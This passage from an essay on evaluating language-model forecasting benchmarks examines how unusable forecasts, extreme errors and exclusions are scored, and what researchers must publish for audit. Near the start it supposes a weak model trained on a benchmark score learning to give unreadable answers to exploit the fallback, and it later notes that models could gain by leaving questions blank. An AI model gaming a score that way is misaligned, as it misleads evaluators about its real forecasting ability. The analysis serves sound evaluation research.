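A small Qwen model that Ye and colleagues used in a training experiment shows the same problem. Essentially all its answers were readable, and it scored 0.924. Training it to imitate a larger model's research lowered this to 0.749, but on yes-or-no questions the trained model still scored 0.539, worse than the 0.500 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. If a developer trained a weak model directly on this score, the model could improve its score by learning to produce unreadable answers. Imitation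 doesn't create that incentive, but Ye and colleagues also suggest using the benchmark for reward-based training.

Their prompts do discourage abstaining. They tell the agent to commit to a forecast and not to hedge. The prompts for the no-tools and memory-free settings don't mention the fallback, so an agent that sees only one of those prompts can't tell that an unusable answer earns the same score as equal probabilities, although its developer can read this in the paper.

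The main averages include unusable reports but leave out forecasts with no record. This affects only GPT-5.6 Sol, with 4 missing records, and Nemotron, with 18, both in the setting where agents pass notes from one date to the next. A separate table of failure rates counts missing records as failures, out of 3,188 forecasts for every model. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 0.53% in that setting equals 17 failures, made up of the 4 missing records and 13 unusable reports.

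Ye and colleagues do not explain the difference. The most likely reason is that an unusable report is evidence that the agent ran and failed to answer, whereas a missing record doesn't show whether the agent or the evaluation software was at fault, so counting it against the agent could be unfair. The failure table measures how often a scheduled forecast produced a usable probability, and by that measure a missing record is a failure whatever caused it.

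The choice of replacement score has little effect here. Scoring the missing forecasts as equal probabilities would change either model's Brier score by less than 0.001. Even if all 18 of Nemotron's missing forecasts received the worst possible score of 2, its average would rise only from 0.688 to about 0.695, roughly level with gpt-oss-120b's 0.696.

### The crowd's forecast in ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) has a much more generous fallback for some of its questions. The benchmark releases 1,000 questions every two weeks and gives teams 24 hours to answer with their models. "Market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, where people have already made forecasts, and "dataset" questions come from regularly updated statistics, such as the number of protests in a country.

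They require a forecast for every question and treat a missing one as the model's error. To keep scores comparable across models and over time, they fill each gap with the crowd's forecast on the day forecasts were due for market questions, and with 0.5 at every time horizon for dataset questions.

Karger and colleagues concede that some people may find the market rule "overly-generous". They chose it because a team could otherwise gain an advantage just by copying the crowd's forecasts from the websites. They also report that the top models gave valid forecasts on every question, so the rule didn't affect them.

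A weaker model could score better on a market question by leaving it blank than by answering it. The benchmark fills a blank with the crowd's forecast from the due date and, until the question resolves, scores it against the crowd's latest forecast. If the crowd was at 60% on the due date and is now at 65%, the blank scores 0.0025. The due-date forecast is also newer than the one Karger and colleagues gave the models in some tests, which came from the day they drew up the questions, ten days before the due date.

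Their 2024 results suggest how much a team could have gained. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.133 on market questions without the crowd's forecasts and 0.107 with them, and 0.138 on dataset questions in both cases. The overall score is the average of the two parts, and the version with the crowd's forecasts was the best language model on the questions that humans also answered. The version without them could have overtaken it by leaving every market question blank, if the crowd's forecasts scored below 0.107. They quite plausibly did, since two versions of GPT-4 scored 0.095 and 0.096 on those questions when given the older crowd forecasts.

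The rule for dataset questions is far less generous, because a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 and good models score well below that. It may be too harsh on combination questions, which make up half of the 1,000. These ask for the probabilities of four cases: both events happen, only the first, only the second, or neither. If the benchmark fills all four gaps with 0.5, the probabilities add up to 2 and the average Brier score is 0.25. An equally uninformed forecast of 0.25 for each case would score 0.1875.

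### Fixed penalties

Researchers can also assign a bad score to every failure without substituting a forecast for it. OracleProto, for example, gives zero points for refusals and invalid outputs. The total then measures forecasting and reliability together, so a reader can't tell from it which one a weak system lacks.

The ranking can depend on the size of the penalty. The next table gives recalculated Brier scores for four Forecast-Dojo models that had research tools but no notes from earlier dates. The first and last columns of scores are estimates that assume the unusable reports came from questions with a typical number of outcomes.

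| Model | Unusable | Left out | Equal probabilities (published) | Worst score, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.49% | 0.544 | 0.554 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.25% | 0.563 | 0.564 | 0.567 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0.589 | 0.589 | 0.589 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 19.45% | 0.682 | 0.699 | 0.938 |

GPT-5.6 Sol leads the 12 models under the published rule but would drop to about fifth if each failure got the worst score. Scoring failures that way would treat an unreadable answer like complete certainty in something false. This is hard to defend when the user can see that the answer is unreadable and ignore it.

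A harsh penalty also makes fixing the formatting the easiest way to improve a score. In the example with 500 questions and a penalty of 1 for each failure, a developer could lower the Brier score from 0.295 to 0.190 by adding a few lines of code that replace any unreadable answer with 50%. That improvement is many times the usual gap between two models. The user would benefit a little from always getting a number, but the model would be no better at forecasting.

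Penalties for formatting can also arise by accident. Forecast-Dojo matches outcome names exactly. Suppose an agent gives "Leeds United" a 90% chance of winning a football match and gives 5% each to a draw and the other team. Leeds wins, but the official label is "Leeds United FC". The software treats the 90% as probability on an outcome that didn't happen and assigns zero probability to the one that did, so the Brier score is 1.815 instead of 0.015. An unreadable answer would have scored 0.667.

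Such label mismatches can affect research findings as well as rankings. Ye and colleagues found a correlation of 0.74 between how much new evidence a model recorded and how much its forecasts improved over time. When they ignored typographic differences between labels, the correlation fell to 0.60.

Measures such as MAE have no upper limit, so any penalty for an unusable forecast is somewhat arbitrary. The last observed value is a better substitute because its error at least reflects how hard that sample was to forecast.

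### Capping extreme errors

Capping keeps extreme-error rows in the average but limits each row's error to a fixed maximum. In the example from the discussion of thresholds, system A misses by 2 on all 100 samples, and system B misses by 1 on 90 samples and by 50 on the other 10.

| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all errors | 2.0 | 5.9 |
| Leave out errors above 20 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
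| Count errors above 20 as 20 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Count errors above 5 as 5 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Median error | 2 | 1 |
| 95th percentile of errors | 2 | 50 |

With a cap of 20, B's ten failures still count against it, and A ranks first. B's capped mean of 2.9 equals the minimum that a reader could calculate from the share of dropped rows and the threshold. Capping also avoids the sudden jump at the threshold. If B's ten bad errors grow from 19 to 21, its capped mean rises from 2.8 to 2.9.

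However, under the cap, an error of 21 counts the same as one of a million, and the ranking can still depend on the cap's level. Any cap below 11 puts B ahead of A.

*Context is Key* (Williams, Ashok and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 71 forecasting tasks that combine a time series with text the model needs. It caps its score at 5. The score is based on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), calculated from 25 forecasts that the model makes for each instance of a task. The CRPS is the average distance between the forecasts and the truth, minus half the average distance between pairs of forecasts. If all 25 forecasts are the same, the CRPS equals the absolute error.

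They divide the result by the typical range of the true values in that task, so series with large values don't dominate. In many tasks, they also give half the weight to the part of the series the text is most relevant to. They add a penalty of ten times the size of the violation if the forecasts break a limit set by the text.

Any score above 5 counts as 5 in the averages, so that a few extreme values don't distort them. Williams and colleagues chose 5 because it is roughly what a forecast would score if it missed by five times the range of the true values. But if the text sets a limit, exceeding it by half that range throughout is enough to reach 5, because of the tenfold penalty for breaking it.

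We can use the published counts to estimate what the scores would have been with deletion instead. There were 355 instances per model, and lower scores are better. The averages here weight every instance equally, and the last column assumes that the published averages include the cap.

| Model | Scores above 5 | Average with the cap | Average with those left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B, with text | 0 | 0.165 | 0.165 |
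| GPT-4o, with text | 5 | 0.252 | 0.184 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, with text | 7 | 0.343 | 0.249 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, numbers only | 0 | 0.258 | 0.258 |

GPT-4o's five failures are 1.4% of its instances but account for 28% of its total score, even with the cap. For Qwen-2.5-0.5B, deleting failures instead of capping them would reverse a finding. With the cap, giving this small model the text makes its forecasts worse on average. Deleting the seven failures would have made the text seem to help slightly. It would also have hidden the fact that the text sometimes causes a disastrous forecast, which a user would want to know.

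Capping can also encourage forecasters to bet on the likelier outcome and ignore the other one, because errors beyond the cap are not penalized further. Suppose a takeover has a 0.4 probability of succeeding, and a share will be worth \$100 if it succeeds and \$40 if it fails. The average, \$64, is the forecast with the lowest expected squared error. But if the researchers cap the squared error at 400, which is a miss of \$20, a forecast of \$64 has a capped error of 400 whatever happens. A forecast of \$40 has an error of 0 if the takeover fails and a capped error of 400 if it succeeds, or 160 on average.

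This works against one of Williams and colleagues' aims for their score, that no other forecast should score better on average than the correct one. A cap as loose as theirs should rarely change which forecast scores best, because few sensible forecasts come near it.

The log loss needs a cap more than most measures, because it is infinite when a forecaster gives zero probability to something that happens. Ye and colleagues count any probability below 0.001 as 0.001, so the largest possible loss is 6.91. The drawback is that a model gets the same loss for calling an event impossible as for giving it a one-in-a-thousand chance.

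### Medians, quantiles and ranks

The median error describes a typical sample. Researchers can include unusable forecasts in it without inventing a value for them, by treating their errors as larger than any real error. The median is still finite as long as fewer than half the forecasts fail.

The median error barely reflects the worse half of the forecasts. B's median would still be 1 if it had 49 disastrous forecasts instead of 10. A developer could exploit this by improving forecasts for the easier samples and neglecting the rest. A high quantile is more informative about failures. Only the worst 5% of errors exceed the 95th percentile, which is 50 for B and 2 for A. It would also be 50 if B had missed by 50 on every sample, so it should be reported with another measure.

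Judging probability forecasts by their median score rewards overconfidence. Suppose 70 of 100 events happen and a forecaster correctly gives each one a 70% chance. Its Brier score is 0.09 on the 70 events that happen and 0.49 on the other 30, so its median is 0.09 and its mean is 0.21. If it gave every event a 100% chance instead, its median would improve to 0 but its mean would worsen to 0.30.

Researchers can also limit the effect of an extremely bad forecast by ranking the systems on each task and averaging the ranks, since a system can't do worse than last place. In the main table of Context is Key, GPT-4o had the best average rank, 4.38 against 4.52 for Llama-3.1-405B, despite a much worse average score. But ranks depend on which other systems are in the comparison. In the full table, which includes many more models and settings, Llama has the better average rank, 7.96 against 8.63.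 Both gaps are small compared with their margins of error.

Another option is to count the tasks on which a system meets some standard. *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (Ashok, Williams and colleagues, 2025) counts the Context is Key tasks on which the text cuts a model's error by at least 50%. A catastrophic forecast then counts the same as any other failure to reach that threshold. The paper also reports results for other thresholds between 30% and 80%, so readers can check whether the findings depend on the choice of 50%.

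### A separate failure rate

Finally, researchers can report the average score over usable forecasts separately from the share of forecasts that failed. This distinguishes forecast accuracy from reliability. An agent can still improve its average by refusing hard questions, but its reported failure rate will rise.

Retries can hide that rate. When nothing forced the output into the right format, Williams and colleagues rejected invalid forecasts and drew new ones. The larger models needed one to three attempts to collect 25 valid forecasts, while some smaller ones needed up to ten. The final scores don't reflect this difference, but anyone using the smaller models would have to wait and pay for the extra attempts.

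In Forecast-Dojo, GPT-5.6 Sol's Brier score improved from 0.554 to 0.546 when it could keep notes between dates, because it failed less often. Its failure rate fell from 4.49% to 0.53%. Replacing that many fallback scores of about 0.77 with ordinary scores of about 0.55 would improve the average by roughly 0.009, which accounts for the whole gain. When Ye and colleagues compared only cases in which the model gave a usable forecast both with and without notes, the notes made the score worse by 0.001.

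The average score on usable forecasts and the failure rate don't give a single ranking, but readers can work out how large the penalty for a failure would have to be to change their choice. By the estimates in the Forecast-Dojo table above, GPT-5.6 Sol averages 0.544 when it gives a usable forecast and GPT-5.5 averages 0.563 (lower is better), but Sol fails far more often. Sol comes out ahead if each failure is scored below about 1.0 on the scale from 0 to 2, which is the score for giving the true outcome of a yes-or-no question a 29% chance. Someone who can fall back on 50% when a model fails would score only 0.5 on those questions and would do better with Sol, while someone who needs an answer every time might reasonably prefer GPT-5.5.

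## Can scores with different sample counts be compared?

TimeClaw's results tables compare averages that may cover different rows. Liu and colleagues left out extreme errors when they scored TimeClaw, but most of the competing scores match figures from the MTBench paper, which doesn't document a similar exclusion. Part of TimeClaw's lead could therefore come from leaving out those errors. Scoring every system on the same samples is fairer, but it can hide the failures of a system that often gives no forecast.

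### Where the competing scores come from

In the finance-prediction table, all six figures for each of GPT-4o, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen-3 and Llama-3 match those that Chen and colleagues published in February 2026 for models given both news and prices. GPT-5.4 isn't in the MTBench paper, so Liu and colleagues presumably ran it themselves, with the same exclusions as TimeClaw.

A threshold can only lower an average error, so if Chen and colleagues didn't use one, the comparison favours TimeClaw. How much this matters depends on the size of the lead. On the 7-day stock task, TimeClaw has an MAE of 1.341, and the best copied score is GPT-4o's 1.596. Leaving out one TimeClaw forecast in 200 would account for the whole gap if those forecasts missed by about \$52 on average. On the 7-day temperature task, TimeClaw's MSE is 10.7 and the best copied score is 17.6. To produce that gap, the threshold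 would have had to remove about 8% of TimeClaw's forecasts, with an average squared error of 100, which is much less likely.

The averages may also cover different stocks. GPT-5.4's MAE on the 30-day stock task is 53% higher than GPT-4o's, yet its MAPE is 14% lower. That could happen if GPT-5.4 made its largest errors on high-priced stocks, or if Liu and colleagues tested it on higher-priced stocks than Chen and colleagues used for GPT-4o.

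A few of the weather figures don't match. For GPT-4o's forecasts of the next day's high, Liu and colleagues give an MSE of 26.03, which is MTBench's figure without the text. MTBench's figure with the text is 19.58. TimeClaw's MSE is 10.90, lower than both, so the mismatch doesn't change the ranking.

### Systems missing from the tables

Liu and colleagues report that TimeClaw has the best result on 27 of their 30 metrics, but that count depends on which systems they included. MTBench's February 2026 table also has a row for OpenAI's o3, which is absent from TimeClaw's. It is better than TimeClaw on five of the six finance-prediction metrics:

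| Metric (lower is better) | o3 | TimeClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Stock price, 7-day, MAE | 0.929 | 1.341 |
| Stock price, 7-day, MAPE | 1.324 | 1.835 |
| Stock price, 30-day, MAE | 1.704 | 2.032 |
| Stock price, 30-day, MAPE | 2.231 | 2.977 |
| MACD, 7-day, MSE | 0.246 | 0.201 |
| MACD, 30-day, MSE | 0.586 | 1.111 |

GPT-5.1 is missing too. Qwen-3 is in the prediction tables but not the finance reasoning table, where its 90.0% on the 7-day multiple-choice questions would beat TimeClaw's 86.8%. If the tables included every system that Chen and colleagues tested with text, TimeClaw would come first on 15 of the 30 metrics and tie on one.

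One of TimeClaw's own tools might even have done better alone. TimeClaw can call Chronos, a forecasting model trained on many kinds of time series. Chen and colleagues give a small version of Chronos an MAE of 1.150 on the 7-day stock task, using prices only, against TimeClaw's 1.341. (TimeClaw may use a different version.)

Leaving out a system can improve TimeClaw's rank but doesn't change its score, and anyone with the MTBench paper can add the missing system. Leaving out rows can change the score itself, and readers can't add those rows back. If the threshold lowered TimeClaw's errors and Chen and colleagues didn't use one, o3's true lead on stock prices is larger than the table shows.

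### Two comparisons of TimeClaw and GPT-5.4

The comparison with GPT-5.4 is more reliable, since the same team presumably tested both systems the same way. TimeClaw leads on all 30 metrics, but some of the leads are tiny. For the next day's low, its MSE is 10.507 and GPT-5.4's is 10.530. If TimeClaw's average left out just one of the 2,000 weather samples, and that forecast was off by 8 °C, including it would put GPT-5.4 ahead.

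Liu and colleagues also compare the two systems on the same samples for two weather tasks. They report an RMSE for one of them, and the table below shows its square to match the main results.

| Task | Comparison | GPT-5.4 | TimeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future trend, accuracy | Main table | 0.521 | 0.525 |
| Future trend, accuracy | Same samples | 0.423 | 0.479 |
| 14-day temperature, MSE | Main table | 20.98 | 13.53 |
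| 14-day temperature, MSE | Same samples | 20.99 | 14.09 |

On the temperature task, the two comparisons give similar results. TimeClaw's MSE is 36% lower than GPT-5.4's in the main table and 33% lower on the same samples. On the trend task, the systems are almost level in the main table, but TimeClaw is 5.6 percentage points ahead on the same samples. Both systems do worse on those samples than in the main table.

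The paper doesn't explain the differences, which could come from different samples, runs or ways of averaging. On the temperature task, GPT-5.4's two results agree, but TimeClaw's RMSE rises from 3.678 in the main average to 3.753 in the paired one. The simplest change in averaging, calculating an RMSE for each forecast and then averaging those, can't explain the rise because it would lower the figure on the same rows. The main average may leave out some bad TimeClaw forecasts that the paired one includes. Thirteen such forecasts in 2,000, with an average MSE of 100, would be enough to produce the rise. A second run of TimeClaw would explain it just as well.

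The paired comparison should be the better guide to which system predicts trends more accurately, but Liu and colleagues don't say how many samples it covers. If there were 71, the smallest number that fits the accuracies, TimeClaw got 34 right and GPT-5.4 got 30. The evidence for TimeClaw would be strongest if it got the same 30 right plus four more. Even then, two equally good systems would split those four samples 4–0, in favor of one or the other, one time in eight. With 2,000 samples, the same 5.6-point gap would be good evidence that TimeClaw is better.

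### How much the choice of questions matters

An average score can depend far more on which questions it covers than on which system answered them. In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026), differences between questions accounted for 85.2% of the variation in seven models' Brier scores, while differences between models accounted for 0.5%. The second figure is uncertain because it is based on only seven models, but the gap is very large.

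This is partly because some outcomes are much easier to predict than others. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of 50 questions with a 50% chance of "yes" and 50 about rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who states those probabilities averages 0.25 on the first 50 and 0.0475 on the rest, so its overall score depends heavily on how many questions of each kind are included.

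Leaderboards that run for a long time have this problem even if nobody drops a row, because systems join at different dates. On ForecastBench's leaderboard in April 2026, the leading entries had between 577 and 2,830 resolved questions. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the leaderboard adjusts for this by subtracting an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score, then adding back the average difficulty. For market questions, the estimate is the Brier score of the crowd's forecast. Suppose the crowd gave a 60% chance to something that didn't happen, which scores 0.36, and the average difficulty is 0.12. A forecast of 50% on the same question scores 0.25, which is adjusted to 0.25 − 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.01.

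The adjustment corrects for questions that were hard for every system, but it can't show how a system would have done on questions it failed to answer, which may have been hard for that system in particular. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* treats leaderboard comparisons as approximate and also compares systems on the questions they share. Grok 4.20 and Foresight-32B can't be compared this way, because Grok 4.20 had forecasts only for the first of the paper's two batches of questions and Foresight-32B had them only for the second.

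### Scoring only the shared samples

Researchers who have every system's rows can score only the common subset, the samples for which every compared system has a scorable row. Suppose systems A and B are tested on 60 easy samples and 40 hard ones. A misses by 1 on the easy samples and by 4 on the hard ones. B misses by 0.9 on the easy samples and returns no readable forecast on the hard ones.

| Rows in the average | A's mean error | B's mean error |
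|---|---|---|
| Each system's own scorable rows | 2.2 (100 rows) | 0.9 (60 rows) |
| Common subset | 1.0 (60 rows) | 0.9 (60 rows) |

The separate averages make B look more than twice as accurate, mainly because only A's average includes the hard samples. The common subset removes those samples from A's average and shows that B is slightly better on the easy samples. Both comparisons leave out B's failure on every hard sample. With a fallback forecast in place of B's missing answers, B would be worse than A overall if the fallback missed by more than 4.15 on average.

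When a score has a maximum, you can also calculate best-case and worst-case bounds for the gap between two systems. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which tests how well language models predict individual people's answers, first compares methods on questions where both gave a valid answer, then calculates the smallest and largest gaps possible given the missing answers. Suppose A and B both answer the same 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and B's Brier score on those is 0.03 worse. A also answers the other ten, with a Brier score of 0.20. Over all 100 questions, A leads whatever B would have answered, by 0.007 if B's missing answers would have been perfect and by 0.107 if they would have been as wrong as possible.

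The common subset can change whenever a system joins the comparison. In the example with easy and hard samples, suppose A misses by 0.4 on 20 of the easy samples and by 1.3 on the other 40, which still averages 1.0. If a new system, C, has readable forecasts only for those 20, the common subset shrinks to 20 samples. A's average error is then 0.4 and B's is 0.9, so A ranks ahead of B although neither system's forecasts have changed. The subset can also become small when there are many systems. If 12 systems each answer 95% of the samples and their failures are unrelated, about 54% of the samples remain.

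Using a separate subset for each pair of systems keeps more samples, but the results may not form a ranking. System A could beat B, B could beat C, and C could beat A, each on the samples that pair shares. *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size* (2026) recommends that researchers who average such comparisons state which pairs they included, how they weighted them and how they handled missing outcomes.

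The US National Hurricane Center has to make these choices when it compares its official forecasts with the models it consults. For Atlantic storm tracks, *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) included only models that were available at least two-thirds of the time, because a model with many gaps would have shrunk the sample for all the others. Google DeepMind's model qualified and slightly beat the official forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead. It wasn't available early in the 2025 season, so the comparison leaves out the first two storms for every model. The center reruns its simple baseline models after the season to fill any gaps in them and avoid losing more samples.

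### Tasks with matching errors in CastWorld

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CastWorld*, use shared tasks for a narrower purpose. They wanted to know whether agents that forecast equally well work in different ways. They started with 48 tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-6 Astra had all attempted. For each pair of agents, they kept only the tasks on which both gave valid forecasts with nearly equal errors. At the 10% level, errors u and v are close enough if

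$$\frac{2\lvert u-v\rvert}{u+v} \le 0.10$$

Errors of 0.80 and 0.88 pass this test, but errors of 0.80 and 0.90 don't. Both error measures that Pan and colleagues use had to pass.

They then compared the agents' process scores, which run from 0 to 100 and reflect habits such as checking a forecast before submitting it. The table shows the difference between the two agents' scores and the number of tasks left at each level of matching.

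| Agents compared | 10% level | 5% level | 1% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek minus Astra | 3.64 (14 tasks) | 5.60 (10) | 8.62 (8) |
| DeepSeek minus Qwen | 16.88 (12 tasks) | 17.87 (6) | 20.37 (3) |
| Astra minus Qwen | 13.63 (13 tasks) | 5.16 (10) | 3.21 (5) |

Most of the 48 tasks drop out even at the 10% level. Stricter matching makes the errors more alike, but it also changes which tasks remain. As the matching gets stricter, DeepSeek's lead over Astra more than doubles, and Astra's lead over Qwen falls by three-quarters. Pan and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the 10% matches and present them as descriptive. The method can't rank the agents by accuracy, because it discards every task on which one agent forecast much better than the other.

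### Paired differences and their confidence intervals

If two systems have errors on the same samples, researchers can subtract one error from the other on each sample and average the differences. This gives the same gap as subtracting the two averages, but usually with less uncertainty. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives the 95% confidence interval as

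$$\bar d \pm 1.96 \times \frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}$$

where $\bar d$ is the mean difference, $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of shared samples.

Suppose two systems, A and B, forecast the same 100 samples, and B's mean error is 0.5 higher than A's. Each system's errors have a standard deviation of 3, mostly because some samples are harder than others. Treating the two sets of errors as unrelated gives a 95% interval for the difference in mean error of −0.33 to 1.33, so the systems could easily be equally good. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.9, because both systems have larger errors on the same samples, the per-sample differences have a standard deviation of only 1.34. The interval based on those differences is 0.24 to 0.76, which is fairly strong evidence that A is better.

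This extra precision requires no new forecasts if both systems have already answered the same questions, and both *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommend it. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) uses a version based on resampling. It shifts the differences in Brier score so that they average zero, then draws 10,000 random samples from them to estimate what gaps chance alone would produce. This can detect a system that is only slightly better on every question, which separate intervals would probably miss. However, the method needs both systems' individual forecasts, so the paper couldn't use it against some earlier results whose forecasts hadn't been published.

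The formula above also assumes that the samples are independent. MTBench's weather set has 40 samples from each airport, and two samples from the same spell of weather may test almost the same thing. Treating such samples as independent would make the interval too narrow.

Pan and colleagues deal with this by resampling whole blocks of time. In one test, they allowed DeepSeek either 6 or 30 rounds of work on each task. Its error, scaled to be comparable across series, was 0.0389 higher with 6 rounds (95% interval 0.0094 to 0.0706), so more rounds probably helped. In another test, they stopped the agent from gathering new information after its first forecast. This raised the error by 0.0224, with an interval from −0.0043 to 0.0517, so the restriction may have made no difference.

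With 6 rounds, DeepSeek had valid forecasts for only 360 of 410 tasks. Pan and colleagues let the agent complete or repair its forecasts for the other 50, then reran the few tasks that still had no valid forecast, without selecting runs by their error. Dropping the 50 tasks instead would have made the 6-round setting look better than it was if those tasks were harder than average.

A paired interval describes only the samples that both systems answered. In the earlier example with 60 easy samples, B's lead of 0.1 could have a very narrow interval, but B would still have no forecasts for the 40 hard ones.

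### Scores from benchmarks with different rules

Two benchmarks rarely share samples, so researchers can't usually compare their scores on a common subset. The benchmarks may also treat failures differently. Pan and colleagues give an invalid final forecast a total score of zero, while Wang and colleagues average the Brier score only over questions with a valid forecast.

Whether a benchmark counts failures can decide which of two agents ranks first, as in the earlier accuracy example. A combined ranking of scores from the two benchmarks would favour agents that happened to fail mostly on the one that doesn't count failures.

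Putting the scores on similar scales doesn't make them comparable. Wang and colleagues convert their Brier scores to the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √BS), which gives 100 to a perfect forecaster and 50 to one who always answers 50%. CastWorld's total score also has a maximum of 100, but it includes failed forecasts and the Brier Index doesn't. CastWorld also gives points for how the agent worked, while the Brier Index measures only forecast accuracy.

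The same problem arises within one benchmark if teams apply different exclusion rules, as may have happened with TimeClaw and MTBench. If the teams kept their forecasts, someone could rescore them all under one rule before ranking the systems. Otherwise the results belong in separate tables.

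## What must be published for an outsider to check the result?

An outsider who wants to rescore a set of forecasts under a different rule needs the individual rows, the reason for each exclusion and the scoring code. To judge whether the researchers chose their rule fairly, the outsider also needs some evidence of when they chose it.

### Disclosed, undisclosed and selective exclusions

Researchers disclose an exclusion policy if they state it in the paper. Liu and colleagues do this for TimeClaw, but they don't give the counts that would show the policy's effect. A policy is undisclosed if it appears only in the scoring code or isn't public. Reporting is selective if researchers choose the policy after seeing how it changes the score.

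Researchers can disclose an exclusion rule and still have chosen it selectively. The statement "We left out errors above 20 °C" doesn't show whether they picked 20 before the run or after trying 10 and 40. Liu and colleagues attribute their thresholds to MTBench. If that is where the thresholds came from, selective reporting would be largely ruled out, but readers can't confirm the source.

An undisclosed rule may be an oversight. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) examines the scoring code of eight peer-reviewed benchmarks that ask multiple-choice questions about images. When the parser finds no answer in a reply, three of the benchmarks choose the option whose text is most similar to the reply, two choose at random, and one assumes "yes". None of the eight benchmark papers reports how such choices affect the scores.

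### Reaching a preferred result without changing a row

Hasan and Lwowski also saved the outputs of five open models and scored them under different rules. On MMAD, a benchmark about defects in industrial parts, Pixtral-12B scores 44.4% if unreadable answers count as wrong, and 65.6% if the software picks the most similar option for them. One model replied "The object is a nail" when asked whether a part was defective, and MMAD's code counted this as a correct "yes".

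The score also depends on which letter the parser keeps as the answer. One reasoning model repeats the answer options before giving its answer. It scores 78.4% if the parser keeps the last letter it finds and 68.9% if it keeps the first, and MMAD's public code contains both versions. All of this model's replies were readable, so a count of unreadable answers would not have revealed this difference.

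On another benchmark, ScienceQA, the parser accepts "The answer is B." but rejects "The answer is (B)." Accepting both raises Llama-3.2-11B's score from 44.8% to 74.3% and moves it from last place to fourth of five. However, when Hasan and Lwowski kept each parser fixed and changed only the treatment of unreadable answers, they found no reliable change in the order of the models.

Choosing the threshold for extreme errors gives an evaluator similar freedom. In a hypothetical benchmark, two systems, Heron and Kestrel, are each asked to forecast 1,000 noon temperatures. Heron has 935 ordinary forecasts that miss by 2.2 °C on average, 20 that miss by 30 °C and five that miss by 52 °C. Kestrel has 960 ordinary forecasts that miss by 2.0 °C on average and 30 that miss by 15 °C. The remaining forecasts, 40 for Heron and 10 for Kestrel, are missing or unusable.

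| Threshold | Argument for it | Heron's mean error | Kestrel's mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | A forecast that misses by more is useless | 2.20 °C | 2.00 °C |
| 20 °C | An earlier paper used it | 2.20 °C | 2.39 °C |
| 40 °C | A larger miss must be a typing error or the wrong unit | 2.78 °C | 2.39 °C |

All three arguments are reasonable, so someone could choose 20 °C to make Heron win or either of the other options to make Kestrel win.

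A retry rule could also put Heron first, even if every row in the log is genuine. Suppose the evaluator treats any miss above 20 °C as a malfunction and reruns the sample. Kestrel gets no reruns because it never missed by that much. If Heron's 25 reruns miss by the usual 2.2 °C, its mean error without any threshold falls from 3.04 °C to 2.20 °C.

Two parsers, three thresholds and two retry rules give an evaluator 12 possible scores for each system. Clinical trials have a similar problem when researchers check the results repeatedly as they come in. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting clinical trials, says that five checks at the usual 5% significance level raise the chance of a false positive to about 19%. Scores from the same rows under different rules probably overlap more than the results of those repeated checks, so the inflation may be smaller, but trying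 more rules still makes a false positive more likely.

All of this can happen without bad intent. Developers naturally read their own system's rejected replies first and adjust the parser to fit them. A competitor's replies may have an equally harmless quirk that nobody looks for.

Researchers sometimes have a good reason to change a rule late, and they can publish the results under both the old and new rules. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), a study of forced choices between A and B, a loose parser had extracted letters from replies in which the model declined to choose. The researchers switched to counting only replies that begin with A or B. They published how many replies they collected, used and dropped for each model, along with the results before and after the change. All 40 dropped replies came from one model, Haiku, and 26 concerned a single item.

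Researchers can also disclose how many analyses they tried. In *From Forecast Scores to Auditable Benchmarks*, Wen and Gui tested a forecasting agent on 24 past events and found that splitting the future into branching timelines lowered its Brier score from 0.282 to 0.214. They state that they explored multiple comparisons and present the numbers as descriptive. For future tests, they propose pre-registration, or publishing a dated plan before the run. Such a plan is the best evidence against selective reporting, because a finished paper doesn't show when the researchers chose a threshold.

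### Why a private log is not enough

If TimeClaw's excluded rows are kept only in a private log, only the people who hold it can audit them. An outsider can't try another threshold, check whether the dropped forecasts were typing errors or serious failures, or confirm that the log still exists. An offer to share the log on request helps only while someone still has it and is willing to send it.

Researchers who keep their log private can partly remedy this by publishing a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If they later show the log to an auditor, a matching hash proves that they haven't edited it since publishing the hash, but not that it was complete to begin with. Ma and colleagues record hashes of OracleProto's source data and analysis inputs.

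### The items an outsider needs

- **Each row's output and error.** These let anyone apply a different threshold or fallback. Running the agents again is a poor substitute, because, as Ma and colleagues point out, providers update their models and search results change.
- **A reason code for each exclusion.** A reader can then separate refusals from server outages and apply the test for valid exclusions.
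- **The parser and scoring code, with its version.** The researchers behind *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, recorded what each paper described separately from what its released code did, because the two can disagree. A link to code that may change next month isn't enough.
- **The threshold values.** The paper should also give the units, the error measure that each threshold applies to and the date when the researchers set it.
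- **N and n for every system and metric.** A single count for the whole benchmark can hide large differences. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a parser failed on 0.3% of Llama-3 8B's answers to an easy science test and 25.2% of its answers to a hard one, GPQA. On GPQA it failed on only 7.4% of the answers from the larger Llama-3 70B.

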